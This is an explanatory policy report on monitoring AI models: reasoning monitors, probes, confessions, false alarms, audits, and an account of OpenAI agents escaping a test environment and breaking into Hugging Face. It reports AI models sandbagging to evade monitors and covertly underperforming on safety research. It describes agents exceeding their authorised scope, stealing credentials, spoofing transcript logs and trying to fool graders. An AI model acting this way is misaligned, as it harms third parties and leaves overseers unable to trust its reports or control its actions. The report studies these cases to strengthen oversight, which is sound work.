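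A model that can do this on request could in principle do it to mislead a monitor. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform secretly in a test of dangerous knowledge, a monitor that read only its reasoning caught about one case in ten, whereas the same monitor had caught nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably would not be able to catch such underperformance reliably. In one experiment, merely telling Astra about the monitor led it to write less, although OpenAI had instructed it to carry out the attack itself.

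These results are bad for monitors that read only the model's reasoning, but less bad for monitoring overall. Astra's actions were easier to interpret than Sol's in OpenAI's standard tests. In the sabotage tests, monitors that saw both reasoning and actions missed very little, because it is difficult to disable a safeguard without issuing a command to do so. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. The difficult cases are the ones where a bad action looks like an honest mistake, and the reasoning matters most in those cases.

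OpenAI released Astra anyway, on the grounds that it was better aligned than Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But a model that reveals less could also attract fewer flags, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. The improvement may well be real, because OpenAI had other alignment tests and Astra's actions had become more transparent. Still, a regulator would need to know that the monitor worked as well as before to accept fewer flags as proof of better conduct.

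OpenAI has not explained the decline. It was fairly confident that it had not significantly graded Astra's reasoning directly, and that changes to the model's architecture had not caused the increase in control. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites press reports, which OpenAI has not categorically confirmed, that Astra uses a "looped" transformer, which can do more reasoning before it writes anything. The paper also reports that Google DeepMind found its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, though its reasoning was still legible.

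The trend has not reversed. The blogger thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's November system card rated GPT-6.2 Astra as better than GPT-6 Astra at evading reasoning monitors in some tests. Tomek Korbak, now a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Transformer that monitorability has "no good substitute now".

### Reading the numbers inside the model

The most developed alternative is a probe, a small detector that reads a model's internal activity instead of its words. At each layer, the model represents what it is processing as a list of numbers, often thousands long. To build a linear probe, researchers collect these lists from conversations they have labelled harmful or harmless. They calculate a weight for each number so that the weighted sum tends to be high for harmful conversations and low for harmless ones.

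Suppose the list has only three numbers, the weights are 2, −1 and 0.5, and the probe raises an alert when the score is above 3. A request that produces the activity (3, 1, 2) scores 6 − 1 + 1 = 6 and triggers an alert. One that produces (1, 2, 2) scores 2 − 2 + 1 = 1 and passes. The model computes the list anyway, so running the probe takes only a few extra multiplications.

Companies already use probes on real traffic. In January 2026, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic described Constitutional Classifiers++, a system that combines probes with separate classifier models to block requests such as those for help with weapons. It refused about 0.05 per cent of production traffic and used about a fortieth as much computation as the classifier they compared it with. If nearly all that traffic was harmless, the system's false-alarm rate was at most about one in 2,000.

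That is a good result, but the system looks for people misusing a model, not for a model secretly working against its developer. Researchers can produce thousands of labelled examples of misuse requests. They have far fewer confirmed examples of a model working against its developer, and a probe trained on staged ones may learn to recognise the staging. Probes can also fail outside their training conditions. János Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that probes trained on short inputs did poorly on long ones, and had to redesign them before using probes in Gemini.

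Probe results are also harder for an auditor to check than written reasoning. Anyone who can read English can judge whether a flagged passage of reasoning is suspicious, but to establish what a score of 6 means, the auditor would need access to the model's internals and a set of test cases. OpenAI lists activation monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating. The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from the leading developers' industry body, concludes that methods for interpreting a model's internals do not yet provide as much insight as its reasoning does.

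### Models that report their own violations

A developer can also train a model to report when it has broken a rule. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) describes one method. After giving its answer, the model writes a separate "confession" that lists its instructions and states whether it followed them. OpenAI rewards the confession only for honesty and keeps that reward separate from the one for the answer, so a model that cheated to get a good score keeps that score if it reports the cheating.

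OpenAI tested a version of GPT-5 Thinking in situations designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of all cases, including those where it committed no violation. If a model broke its instructions in 220 cases out of 1,000 and failed to confess to 44 of them, the rate would be 4.4 per cent, but one violation in five would have gone unreported. An auditor would need both the overall rate and the share of violations that went unreported.

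Confessions are attractive as alignment records because they are short, readable and specific, but they rely on the model to report its own violations. A model can't confess a violation it doesn't recognise, and one that has a reason to hide a violation may also have a reason to lie about it. In OpenAI's December evaluations, researchers asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had done something "sketchy". A monitor improved less when it saw only the answers than when it also saw the reasoning behind them. OpenAI inferred that the models were not forthcoming in what they told users.

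Later models have also had trouble with ordinary reporting. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October partly because the model did not accurately report what it had and had not done. A confession would be most useful as a lead for an investigator. An auditor could also compare a sample of confessions with the action log, which the model does not write.

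### A component that intervenes while the model runs

*Constitutional Adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, September 2026) describes an add-on that changes how a model behaves as it runs, whereas monitors usually stop an action or call in a person. Lowet and Kurzeja started with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which sets out the values the models should follow. An AI model used it to generate about 18,000 documents. Some were conversations in which an assistant gives advice in a difficult situation, and others were stories about an AI that behaves well. None contained a harmful request or a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training.

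They then trained a small set of adjustments on these documents and left the original model unchanged. A second set came from a similar collection based on a handbook about careful work, with no ethical content. Subtracting the second set from the first removes what the two have in common, such as writing style, and leaves mostly the effect of the values. One version works as follows:

new weights = W + α(C − K)

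Here W stands for the model's original weights, the numbers it learned in training. C is the adjustment from the constitution, K is the adjustment from the handbook, and α sets the strength. At α = 0 the adapter is off, and the operator can raise α for a suspicious user without retraining.

Most of the reported results come from a small model, Qwen3.5-4B. The adapters raised the defence's success rate by about 30 percentage points against attackers who work towards a harmful request over several turns. They also almost eliminated leaks in a simulated office where a model could leak embarrassing information to avoid being shut down. Written safety instructions did about as well against simple attacks, but lost their effect when a long text separated them from the attack. The added text made little difference to the adapters because they act on every word.

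At normal strength, adapters and similar methods increased refusals of harmless test requests by 10 to 18 percentage points, and the adapters also reduced performance in coding and tool use. Lowet and Kurzeja tested only models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than frontier models, and did not test attackers who could see the adapter. The results justify trying adapters on larger models but not requiring them.

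A law about monitors doesn't suit an adapter well, because an adapter detects nothing and produces no alerts. An auditor would have to ask for a record of α over time and for test results at each setting. Vanderelst and Winfield reversed the Ethical Layer with a minus sign, and a negative α would presumably have a similar effect, pushing the model away from the constitution. Whoever controls α therefore needs as much supervision as the model.

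### Nine real alerts in a thousand

When harmful conduct is rare, all these detectors can raise far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. Its monitor catches 90 per cent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones, which would be an excellent result in most of the experiments above. On average, it would flag nine harmful actions and about 1,000 harmless ones each day.

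| | Actions | Share flagged | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| Acceptable | 999,990 | 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | about 1,009 |

Only nine of the 1,009 alerts are real, or about one in 112. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes 84 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than ten people.

Better detection hardly helps, because a monitor that caught all ten harmful actions would still produce about 1,010 alerts, only ten of them real. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent would reduce the total to about 109 alerts, one in twelve of them real. A law that set only a minimum detection rate would therefore push companies towards the less useful improvement, since the easiest way to catch more harmful actions is to flag more actions overall.

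Companies can also add a second, slower monitor that checks the first one's alerts. If it forwarded 90 per cent of the real alerts and 5 per cent of the false ones, reviewers would receive about 58 alerts, eight of them real. This works only if the two monitors make different mistakes, which is less likely if both are versions of the same model.

False alarms matter less when responding to them takes little effort. Korbak and colleagues suggest that a monitor that raises many false alarms could still be useful if the system responded by asking the agent to try again. A thousand retries in a million actions would add little work, but waking an engineer a thousand times would be impractical, so a company has to decide which alerts justify waking someone.

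Even a correct alert takes time to act on. Mint reports that on 20 September 2026 an OpenAI model in training, which was supposed to work offline, found a flaw that let it reach a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours. Alignment records should also include the time from alert to shutdown, because an auditor who checked only whether the monitor had detected this problem would have missed most of the delay.

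The tenth harmful action in the example triggered no alert. To estimate how many harmful actions the monitor missed, an auditor would have to examine a random sample of the actions it passed and also test it on known examples.

### When poor work is the misbehaviour

OpenAI's November 2026 report, *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, shows how hard the missing cases can be to spot. It describes GPT-6 Astra doing worse work on some safety research than on comparable work to improve AI capabilities, without telling the researchers. Extracts in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* show that OpenAI's monitors mostly did not flag this. Staff noticed because their projects were going badly.

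This conduct is hard for each kind of monitor to detect. The actions looked like ordinary failure, which is common in research. The reasoning usually contained no obvious decision to do less, though brief ethical doubts were associated with the drop in performance. Astra's account of its work left out the important fact. OpenAI found the pattern by giving the model matched work under two descriptions and comparing the results across many tasks, which a monitor that judged one action at a time could not have done.

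OpenAI found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety research. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, the company considers excessive caution the most likely explanation but could not rule out motives the model never wrote down. Some of the tasks involved teaching other models to evade monitors, so refusing might have been reasonable, but Astra failed by not refusing openly. A human researcher with the same doubts could have raised them, and the laboratory would have known not to rely on the result.

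IT之家 also reports that one of the automated graders OpenAI used in training tended to favour responses that quietly gave less help over open refusals or complete work. OpenAI could not establish that the grader had caused the behaviour, but the case shows that developers can reward concealment without intending to.

### How training can spoil a monitor

The most direct way to make that mistake is to train a model against its own monitor. A developer who sees alerts about cheating may want to penalise the model for each one. This discourages detectable cheating but also rewards cheating that evades the monitor.

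Suppose a model earns 1 point for passing a programming test and loses 1 point if the monitor flags its reasoning. On a hard test it can behave in three ways:

| Behaviour | Chance of passing | Chance of a flag | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 30% | 0% | 0.3 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Cheats and doesn't write about it | 100% | 0% | 1 |

Before the penalty, both kinds of cheating earned 1 point, and the monitor could catch the kind the model wrote about. With the penalty, training favours silent cheating. Alerts fall to zero and the developer's charts improve, but the monitor is no longer useful. Davies and Bearman cite OpenAI research in which penalising reasoning created this kind of pressure to hide an intention rather than abandon it.

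The pressure can be indirect. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same weights usually produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give polite answers may also make its reasoning more guarded. Human raters who see the reasoning may prefer models whose reasoning looks pleasant. Even a developer who uses the monitor only to find and repair flaws in training tasks may end up selecting, over several generations, models that the monitor fails to catch. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds two more causes, badly specified rewards and accidental leaks of the reasoning into the material that a grader scores.

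A mandate could therefore backfire. If a law fined a company for each alert, or required a model's reasoning to be free of harmful content, the company's easiest response would be to train the model to produce reasoning that looks clean. Compulsory publication of the reasoning might have the same effect. Korbak and colleagues warn that showing reasoning to users could create legal and reputational pressure to make it "look safe", and they decline to recommend for or against showing it.

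A law could also fail by being too specific. If it required only a chain-of-thought monitor, a company could comply while using a model that did nearly all its reasoning internally, where the monitor could not detect it. Banning any training of the reasoning would be the opposite mistake. Korbak and colleagues think it plausible that supervising how a model reasons could make it substantially safer, even if it made the model somewhat less monitorable.

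A better rule would require companies to record and investigate alerts, and would penalize them only for hiding or ignoring them. It could require developers to disclose whether any monitor's output had influenced training, and to keep at least one monitor that they never use in training. These requirements would not prevent indirect pressure, but they would give auditors at least one measurement that the developer had not deliberately trained the model to satisfy.

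### Keeping reasoning readable

These rules assume that models will keep writing their reasoning in a form people can read, but competition may discourage this. A model that reasons without putting each step into words could be cheaper or more capable, and a company that alone gave up this advantage might lose customers. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney, Guest and Araujo treat this as a coordination problem, because everyone might be better off if all developers kept reasoning readable.

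They consider voluntary agreements between companies, domestic policy and international agreements. The choice among these depends on the monitorability tax, their term for the developer's overall cost compared with the benefit to society. If readable reasoning made a model 1 per cent more expensive to run, a promise between companies might be enough. If it doubled the cost, each company would have a strong reason to break the promise, and only enforceable rules that also covered foreign competitors would be likely to hold.

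Nobody knows how large the tax is, so Delaney and colleagues recommend steps that would be useful whatever its size. They say developers should improve their monitorability tests and publish the results, and governments should prepare ways to verify compliance before they need them. They also recommend that outside researchers work on monitoring the next generation of architectures, in case efforts to preserve the present one fail.

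The Frontier Model Forum prefers norms to legal duties. It wants developers to publish monitorability evaluations, avoid training the reasoning to "look nice", prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of thought, and treat monitorability as a key safety feature in design decisions. It does not recommend publishing raw reasoning, for the reason Korbak and colleagues give. The Forum says other considerations may override several of its recommendations, and two of the norms begin with "all else equal". A company could therefore move to an architecture whose reasoning can't be read and still claim to have followed the norms, as long as it had weighed the loss of monitorability.

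### Four indicators and one condition

To hold companies to any of these norms, outsiders need to know whether monitorability is falling. At a July 2026 workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning, Jacob Davies and Oliver Guest presented *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, which proposed that developers give qualified outsiders access to their models' reasoning and report four indicators. Davies and Bearman updated the proposal in November and compared it with what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October.

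| Indicator | Question | Proposed disclosure | Result for all three companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | Can a person read the reasoning? | Average legibility score from 0 to 4 | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Does the text match the computation? | Results of several tests, before and after the final stages of training | Partial |
| Detection | Does the monitoring system catch harmful conduct? | Share of harmful conduct that evades it | Partial |
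| Uplift | How much does reading the reasoning help? | Results for monitors that see actions, reasoning or both | Full |

Faithfulness needs several tests because it can fail in different ways. To find justifications that a model invents after choosing its answer, a tester can add a hint to the question and check whether the reasoning mentions using it. To find hidden codes, the tester can reword the reasoning without changing its meaning. If the model then does worse, the original wording carried information that readers could not see. Other tests alter or remove parts of the reasoning to find out whether the model's answer depends on them.

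The November version makes outside access a fifth indicator. It also adds details of the model's architecture, since a model might keep writing reasoning that it no longer needs. All three companies received "partial" for outside access as well. Outsiders who cannot see the reasoning cannot check the other figures. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI's programming interface supplies only summaries of the reasoning for several of its reasoning models. Davies and Bearman would limit access to embedded evaluators, independent verification organisations, governments and accredited researchers. This would protect companies from rivals who might train their own models on the text and avoid some of the pressure that publication creates.

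Each indicator in the audit has been reported at least in part by some company, which suggests that disclosure is practical. But the companies use different tests and definitions, so their scores cannot be ranked. Davies and Bearman chose not to prescribe tests, partly to make the indicators harder to game, but this also lets a company pick the test on which it does best. A shared set of tests, alongside each company's own, would reduce the problem, provided someone replaced the shared tests as models learned to recognise them.

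Publication alone may not change much. OpenAI disclosed Astra's decline in detail, drew heavy criticism and released the model the same day. Davies and Bearman take this as a sign that reputational damage may not be enough to preserve monitorability. They also describe a stricter proposal from Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, under which a developer that moved away from written reasoning would have to show that monitorability had not suffered. Like affirmative safety, this would put the burden of proof on the developer, but only for one property, which researchers can at least partly measure.

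OpenAI made a voluntary commitment of this kind in the Astra system card, promising not to accept further losses of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it found new ways to demonstrate alignment. It did not specify the limit, and until it does, a compliance auditor has nothing to compare the next model with.

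## The Hugging Face incident: what the records showed and who could read them

In July 2026 OpenAI agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had recorded most of what the agents did, including the reasoning they wrote as they worked. Its technical report, published on 26 August, shows that the company still took 12 days after the agents got out on 8 July to recognise its own models in the break-in. Records kept by Hugging Face helped OpenAI identify them.

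### Monitors in the product but not in the laboratory

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which each agent must attack a target program through one specified flaw. OpenAI wanted to measure their full ability, so it switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking requests. The agents also ran without the standing instructions that OpenAI gives its products and without "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. OpenAI had software that scanned agents' reasoning for signs of trouble, but had focused it mainly on the coding agents its staff used, not on research runs like this one.

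Switching off a block makes sense when testing a model's abilities, because a model that keeps getting blocked can't show what it can do. That reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only watches and raises alerts. At the time, OpenAI's customers had more protection from a released model than Hugging Face had from an unreleased one.

OpenAI later ran auto-review over some of the recorded runs and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. The experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI by then knew what to look for, so the results probably overstate somewhat how well the monitor works.

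### The warnings in the logs

The agents had been misusing an internal store of software packages since the spring. They left notes for one another in it and used it to reach the internet.

| Date (2026) | What the records held | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training use the message board and reach the internet | An internal team noticed |
| 27 June | A security tool reports agents probing the research network | On-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that the run need not stop |
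| 4–5 July | The agents' traffic knocks the store offline, and responders find an unauthorised user and signs of an administrator-level compromise | Took the store offline, rebuilt it without the flaw, and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet by another route | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 19 July | A security tool reports unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
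| 20 July | Stolen credentials match Hugging Face's records | Told Hugging Face |

The alert on 27 June is the most instructive of these because the tool worked and staff correctly identified which test was responsible and how the agents were using the message board, but still let the run continue. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not appreciate the message board's significance at the time, and that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

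Other evidence went unread until after the incident, when OpenAI searched the reasoning and actions from millions of past runs. In one training run that contributed to the main model, agents had increasingly probed systems outside their task, and training had sometimes rewarded them for it. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents had also risen sharply. If an auditor had asked in June whether OpenAI kept records of its training runs, OpenAI could have truthfully said yes, but the auditor would not have learned what the records contained.

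### How the two companies' records met

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion when AI software that sorts its security data connected several weak signals. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company then used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. In hours instead of the usual days, the agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys.

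*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later, fuller timeline that covers about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 clusters, from the early hours of 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July. Hugging Face recovered the actions from logs the agents had left on an outside computing service.

The first commercial models that Hugging Face tried refused to help because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. Outside auditors could easily run into the same refusals, and a law giving them access to logs would be of limited use if they had no capable model that would process the logs.

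Hugging Face could see from the log what the intruder had done but not who it was. On 16 July the company knew that an AI agent system was responsible and had told law enforcement, but it could not identify the model behind it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data.

OpenAI's alert on 19 July concerned agents moving through OpenAI's own systems, and it did not mention Hugging Face either. In the hours before responders began to stop the tests, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stashed with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that during its own investigation it had already replaced two of these credentials and had found the name of one of OpenAI's servers.

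By then nine days had passed since the agents broke in, and seven since Hugging Face shut them out. OpenAI would presumably have found the answer eventually from its own logs alone. But the quickest proof came from comparing those logs with a record OpenAI did not control, as it had in the Volkswagen emissions case.

### The terms of METR's investigation

OpenAI then let outsiders read part of its records. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), sets out the terms:

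- They worked at OpenAI's premises for six days, over three visits, and spoke to nine researchers in some depth.
- They took no payment, but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.
- They answered seven agreed questions, one of which OpenAI had added.
- OpenAI set the period they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July. Nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later.
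- They could describe the terms of the engagement, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information.

The last term was less restrictive in practice than it sounds. METR states at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. But OpenAI allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. METR's private version had more than a hundred, and the public version paraphrases the rest.

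The period matters more because it leaves out the first signs in May and the agents' activity inside OpenAI's systems on 19 July. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation. METR could therefore say very little about the company, although it could say a great deal about the agents.

On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To learn how much this selection left out, METR took a random sample of messages from the agents' message board during the second visit and tried to find the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It could trace only three of the 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the exercise on a larger sample and estimated that the set held roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

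In response, OpenAI invited METR back and provided a much broader set of transcripts, for a total of about 1,300. This time METR could match 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent. It concluded that it had records of slightly over 90 per cent of what the agents did on the message board between 7 and 13 July, with most of the rest lost to truncated files and computer resets.

An auditor can use the same check elsewhere. A company that selects the evidence may unintentionally leave things out, and a second record, even one written by the agents themselves, lets the auditor measure what is missing. The omissions mattered here, since METR learned only on its third visit that some of the agents had successfully falsified entries in their transcripts.

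### What the reasoning added

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Auditors could have learned most of that from an action log. The transcripts also contained chains of thought, which showed what the agents knew and what they were trying to do.

The agents knew they were out of bounds. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted the same problem and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." ExploitGym does contain tasks that nobody can solve as intended, and most of the agents on the message board had been given one. METR searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that thought of alerting a human, none of which did so.

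The reasoning also changed the account of the agents' motive. Hugging Face had reasonably inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic grader worked so they could fool it. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, METR's AI tools found that 97 were interested in the grader and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. The tools classified the grader as the main motive about twice as often as the solutions or transcripts. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely, and the two motives overlap. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would do little to deter an agent that wants to fool the grader.

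Finally, the reasoning exposed tampering with the record of the agents' actions. The agents wrongly believed that the grader would read this record to check that they had solved the task properly. Some worked out how to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST". METR found clear evidence of this spoofing in at least 96 transcripts. All the cases it found were small, obvious trials, though it could not rule out subtler ones.

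A hash chain would have preserved these false entries, since the agents altered the results before they were logged. The agents gave themselves away by describing the trick in their reasoning without trying to disguise it. METR suggests that this may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their reasoning, so the agents had not learned to hide it from a grader. If so, the reasoning, which was the most useful record in the case, was reliable partly because the agents did not expect it to be used against them.

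OpenAI's report says that none of the observed attempts to manipulate the record of tool use affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. METR, however, says the agents altered outputs in the actual transcripts that OpenAI gave it. Both could be right if graders and monitors read some other log, but neither report explains the discrepancy, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

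### Readers that believed what they read

Many of the 1,300 transcripts were millions of tokens long, far more than three people could read in six days. METR handed most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check.

METR found that these tools would often "uncritically adopt" the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, under a harmless-sounding description. The tool that summarised the episode did not explicitly describe this as deceptive. A second tool, asked to review the matter, suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because the other agents on the message board had approved the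 change.

METR saw no sign that the tools' output was deceptive, but it was not confident that it would have noticed. Using one of the models that caused the incident to read the evidence is an obvious weakness, because the same fault could affect both the model's conduct and its reading of the records. Reactor designers try to avoid shared faults of this kind. Hugging Face happened to avoid the problem because it had to use another developer's model.

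The findings still have value, because METR checked its completeness figures in several ways and the verbatim extracts are clear without interpretation. Its finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans is weaker, since it depends on tools whose assessments tended to favor the agents' perspective. METR also says that an investigation of this size would have been completely infeasible in the time it had without AI help.

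### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's report contains almost none of the agents' own words, but it covers the months and systems that METR could not examine. In it, OpenAI says it has extended reasoning monitors to training and evaluation runs for frontier models, and aims to cover every run in which a model can use tools. It wants staff to be notified within 30 minutes of concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and OpenAI expects teams to pause the run if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working on a way to terminate a test automatically if nobody answers.

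OpenAI claims its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is believable, given how openly the agents discussed their plans. But OpenAI made the claim after studying this incident, and it gives no false-alarm rate.

The promise to pause is more important, and a later case suggests it is harder to keep. When a model in training reached a public chatbot in September, the alert came well within the target, as Mint reported, but the run continued for hours. If that alert belonged to the most severe class, OpenAI missed its deadline for pausing by a wide margin.

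### Which duty would have changed the outcome?

A duty to keep logs would not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI already kept them. The duty would matter more at a company with poorer record-keeping, since without logs METR would have had nothing to read. The incident does favour a stricter duty to keep a second copy beyond the agents' reach. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages but could not rule it out. A second copy would have shown whether they had.

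A duty to monitor the logs might well have been enough. It would have put a monitor on the runs that had none, where the agents wrote incriminating text for days. The June alert is a reason for doubt, because people did look then and drew the wrong conclusion.

A compulsory stop looks like the duty most likely to have spared Hugging Face, provided it came with a condition for restarting. A rule requiring a company to halt any run whose agents were probing its network would have stopped this one on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. OpenAI did pause a number of tests after the outage in early July, but it fixed the software flaw the agents had used without changing their behaviour. It restarted on 7 July, and by 00:06 UTC on 8 July agents had reached the internet by another route. The rule would therefore have needed to require something more before a restart, such as an explanation of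 why the agents had done it and some evidence that they wouldn't do it again.

Compulsory reporting would have made little difference if the deadline had been counted from OpenAI's discovery of the harm. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day and the public the day after, faster than any American state law requires. An earlier trigger is more promising. If the compromise that responders found on 5 July had counted as a reportable incident, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 8 July, the day the agents got out again. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, after the incident had ended. OpenAI did report the software flaw to the software's maker on 6 July, but reporting a flaw does not alert anyone that a group of agents is looking for another.

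Reporting duties also have to cover models that a company never releases. A research prototype caused most of the damage. Only a few OpenAI staff used it, and OpenAI never meant to sell it. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover such a model.

The public learned about OpenAI's internal models from OpenAI itself, in instalments. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) stated that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. Its August report added that on 19 July a different unreleased model, from the same family as the forthcoming Astra, had regained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own systems, using material that the earlier agents had left behind. The July statement was accurate, but it could easily have reassured readers more than the facts justified.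 A duty to disclose serious incidents involving internal models, whoever the victim is, would make this less likely.

### A right to investigate

Guaranteed outside access would affect how much anyone learns from the break-in, though access that began only afterwards could not have prevented it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises a proposal that METR made just before its own visit. Companies would log all serious misbehaviour by their agents, and independent researchers would lead, or at least review in depth, investigations of the worst cases. Investigators would ask what motives drove the agents, which parts of training produced those motives, and whether the company's remedies would work. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months.

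| What METR wants investigators to have | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | Only GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had locked away the research prototype and said its own researchers couldn't use it either |
| Complete transcripts, or the test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly complete for one week |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar conduct | None |
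| For the deepest inquiries, retraining without parts of the data | None |

Locking the prototype away was a sensible precaution. Because OpenAI encrypted the model instead of deleting it, an investigator could in principle still test it under supervision. A law on alignment records might require developers to preserve any model involved in a serious incident as evidence.

The case for leaving access voluntary is that it worked quite well. OpenAI opened its records while its own inquiry was still running, twice invited METR back to fill gaps that METR had pointed out, and removed the filters that had been blocking the analysis. METR called the exercise an excellent precedent. If METR had had a legal right to see the records, OpenAI might have brought in lawyers and shared a narrower set of documents.

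The best reply comes from METR, which says it was conscious while drafting that its report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of its judgement calls, although it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with a right of access would not need to worry about future invitations, and the company under investigation would not choose the dates.

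The need probably extends beyond one company. In May 2026, before the break-in, METR published its Frontier Risk Report on agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder, it documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping a test environment, inventing results or hiding what they had done. METR (2026) grades such incidents separately on how far the agent knowingly overstepped its limits and how much it did to conceal this. The 44 cases cannot be converted into a rate, because nobody knows how many runs they came from or how many others went unnoticed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models also hacked real systems during testing.

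The companies in that study could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but METR says they had no editorial control. Both of METR's inquiries therefore depended on what companies agreed to show and to publish. The dates METR could examine included 27 June, when the decision was made to let the test continue, but its questions did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were. Only OpenAI has published an explanation of that decision, and it says it is still reviewing how it responds to such warnings.

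## Alignment audits: what outsiders can find out about a model

An alignment audit usually begins without an incident, unlike METR's investigation, which set out to explain a known attack. Auditors search a finished model for aims or habits that its developer did not intend, such as flattering users, cheating on tests or quietly favouring one country. They may question the model, read its reasoning, examine its internal activity or search its training data.

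An auditor who finds nothing cannot tell whether the model is sound or the search was poor. Researchers therefore test auditing methods on models they have deliberately given a fault, so they know what the audit should find.

### Four teams and one planted fault

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published an early test of this kind, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, in March 2025. They gave a model the hidden aim of getting high scores from its reward model, the software that scores answers during training, even at the user's expense. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Then they trained it to exploit most of those biases, and finally to conceal the aim when questioned. The model also exploited biases that were described in the documents but left out of the later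 training, which suggests it had learned a general aim as well as specific behaviors.

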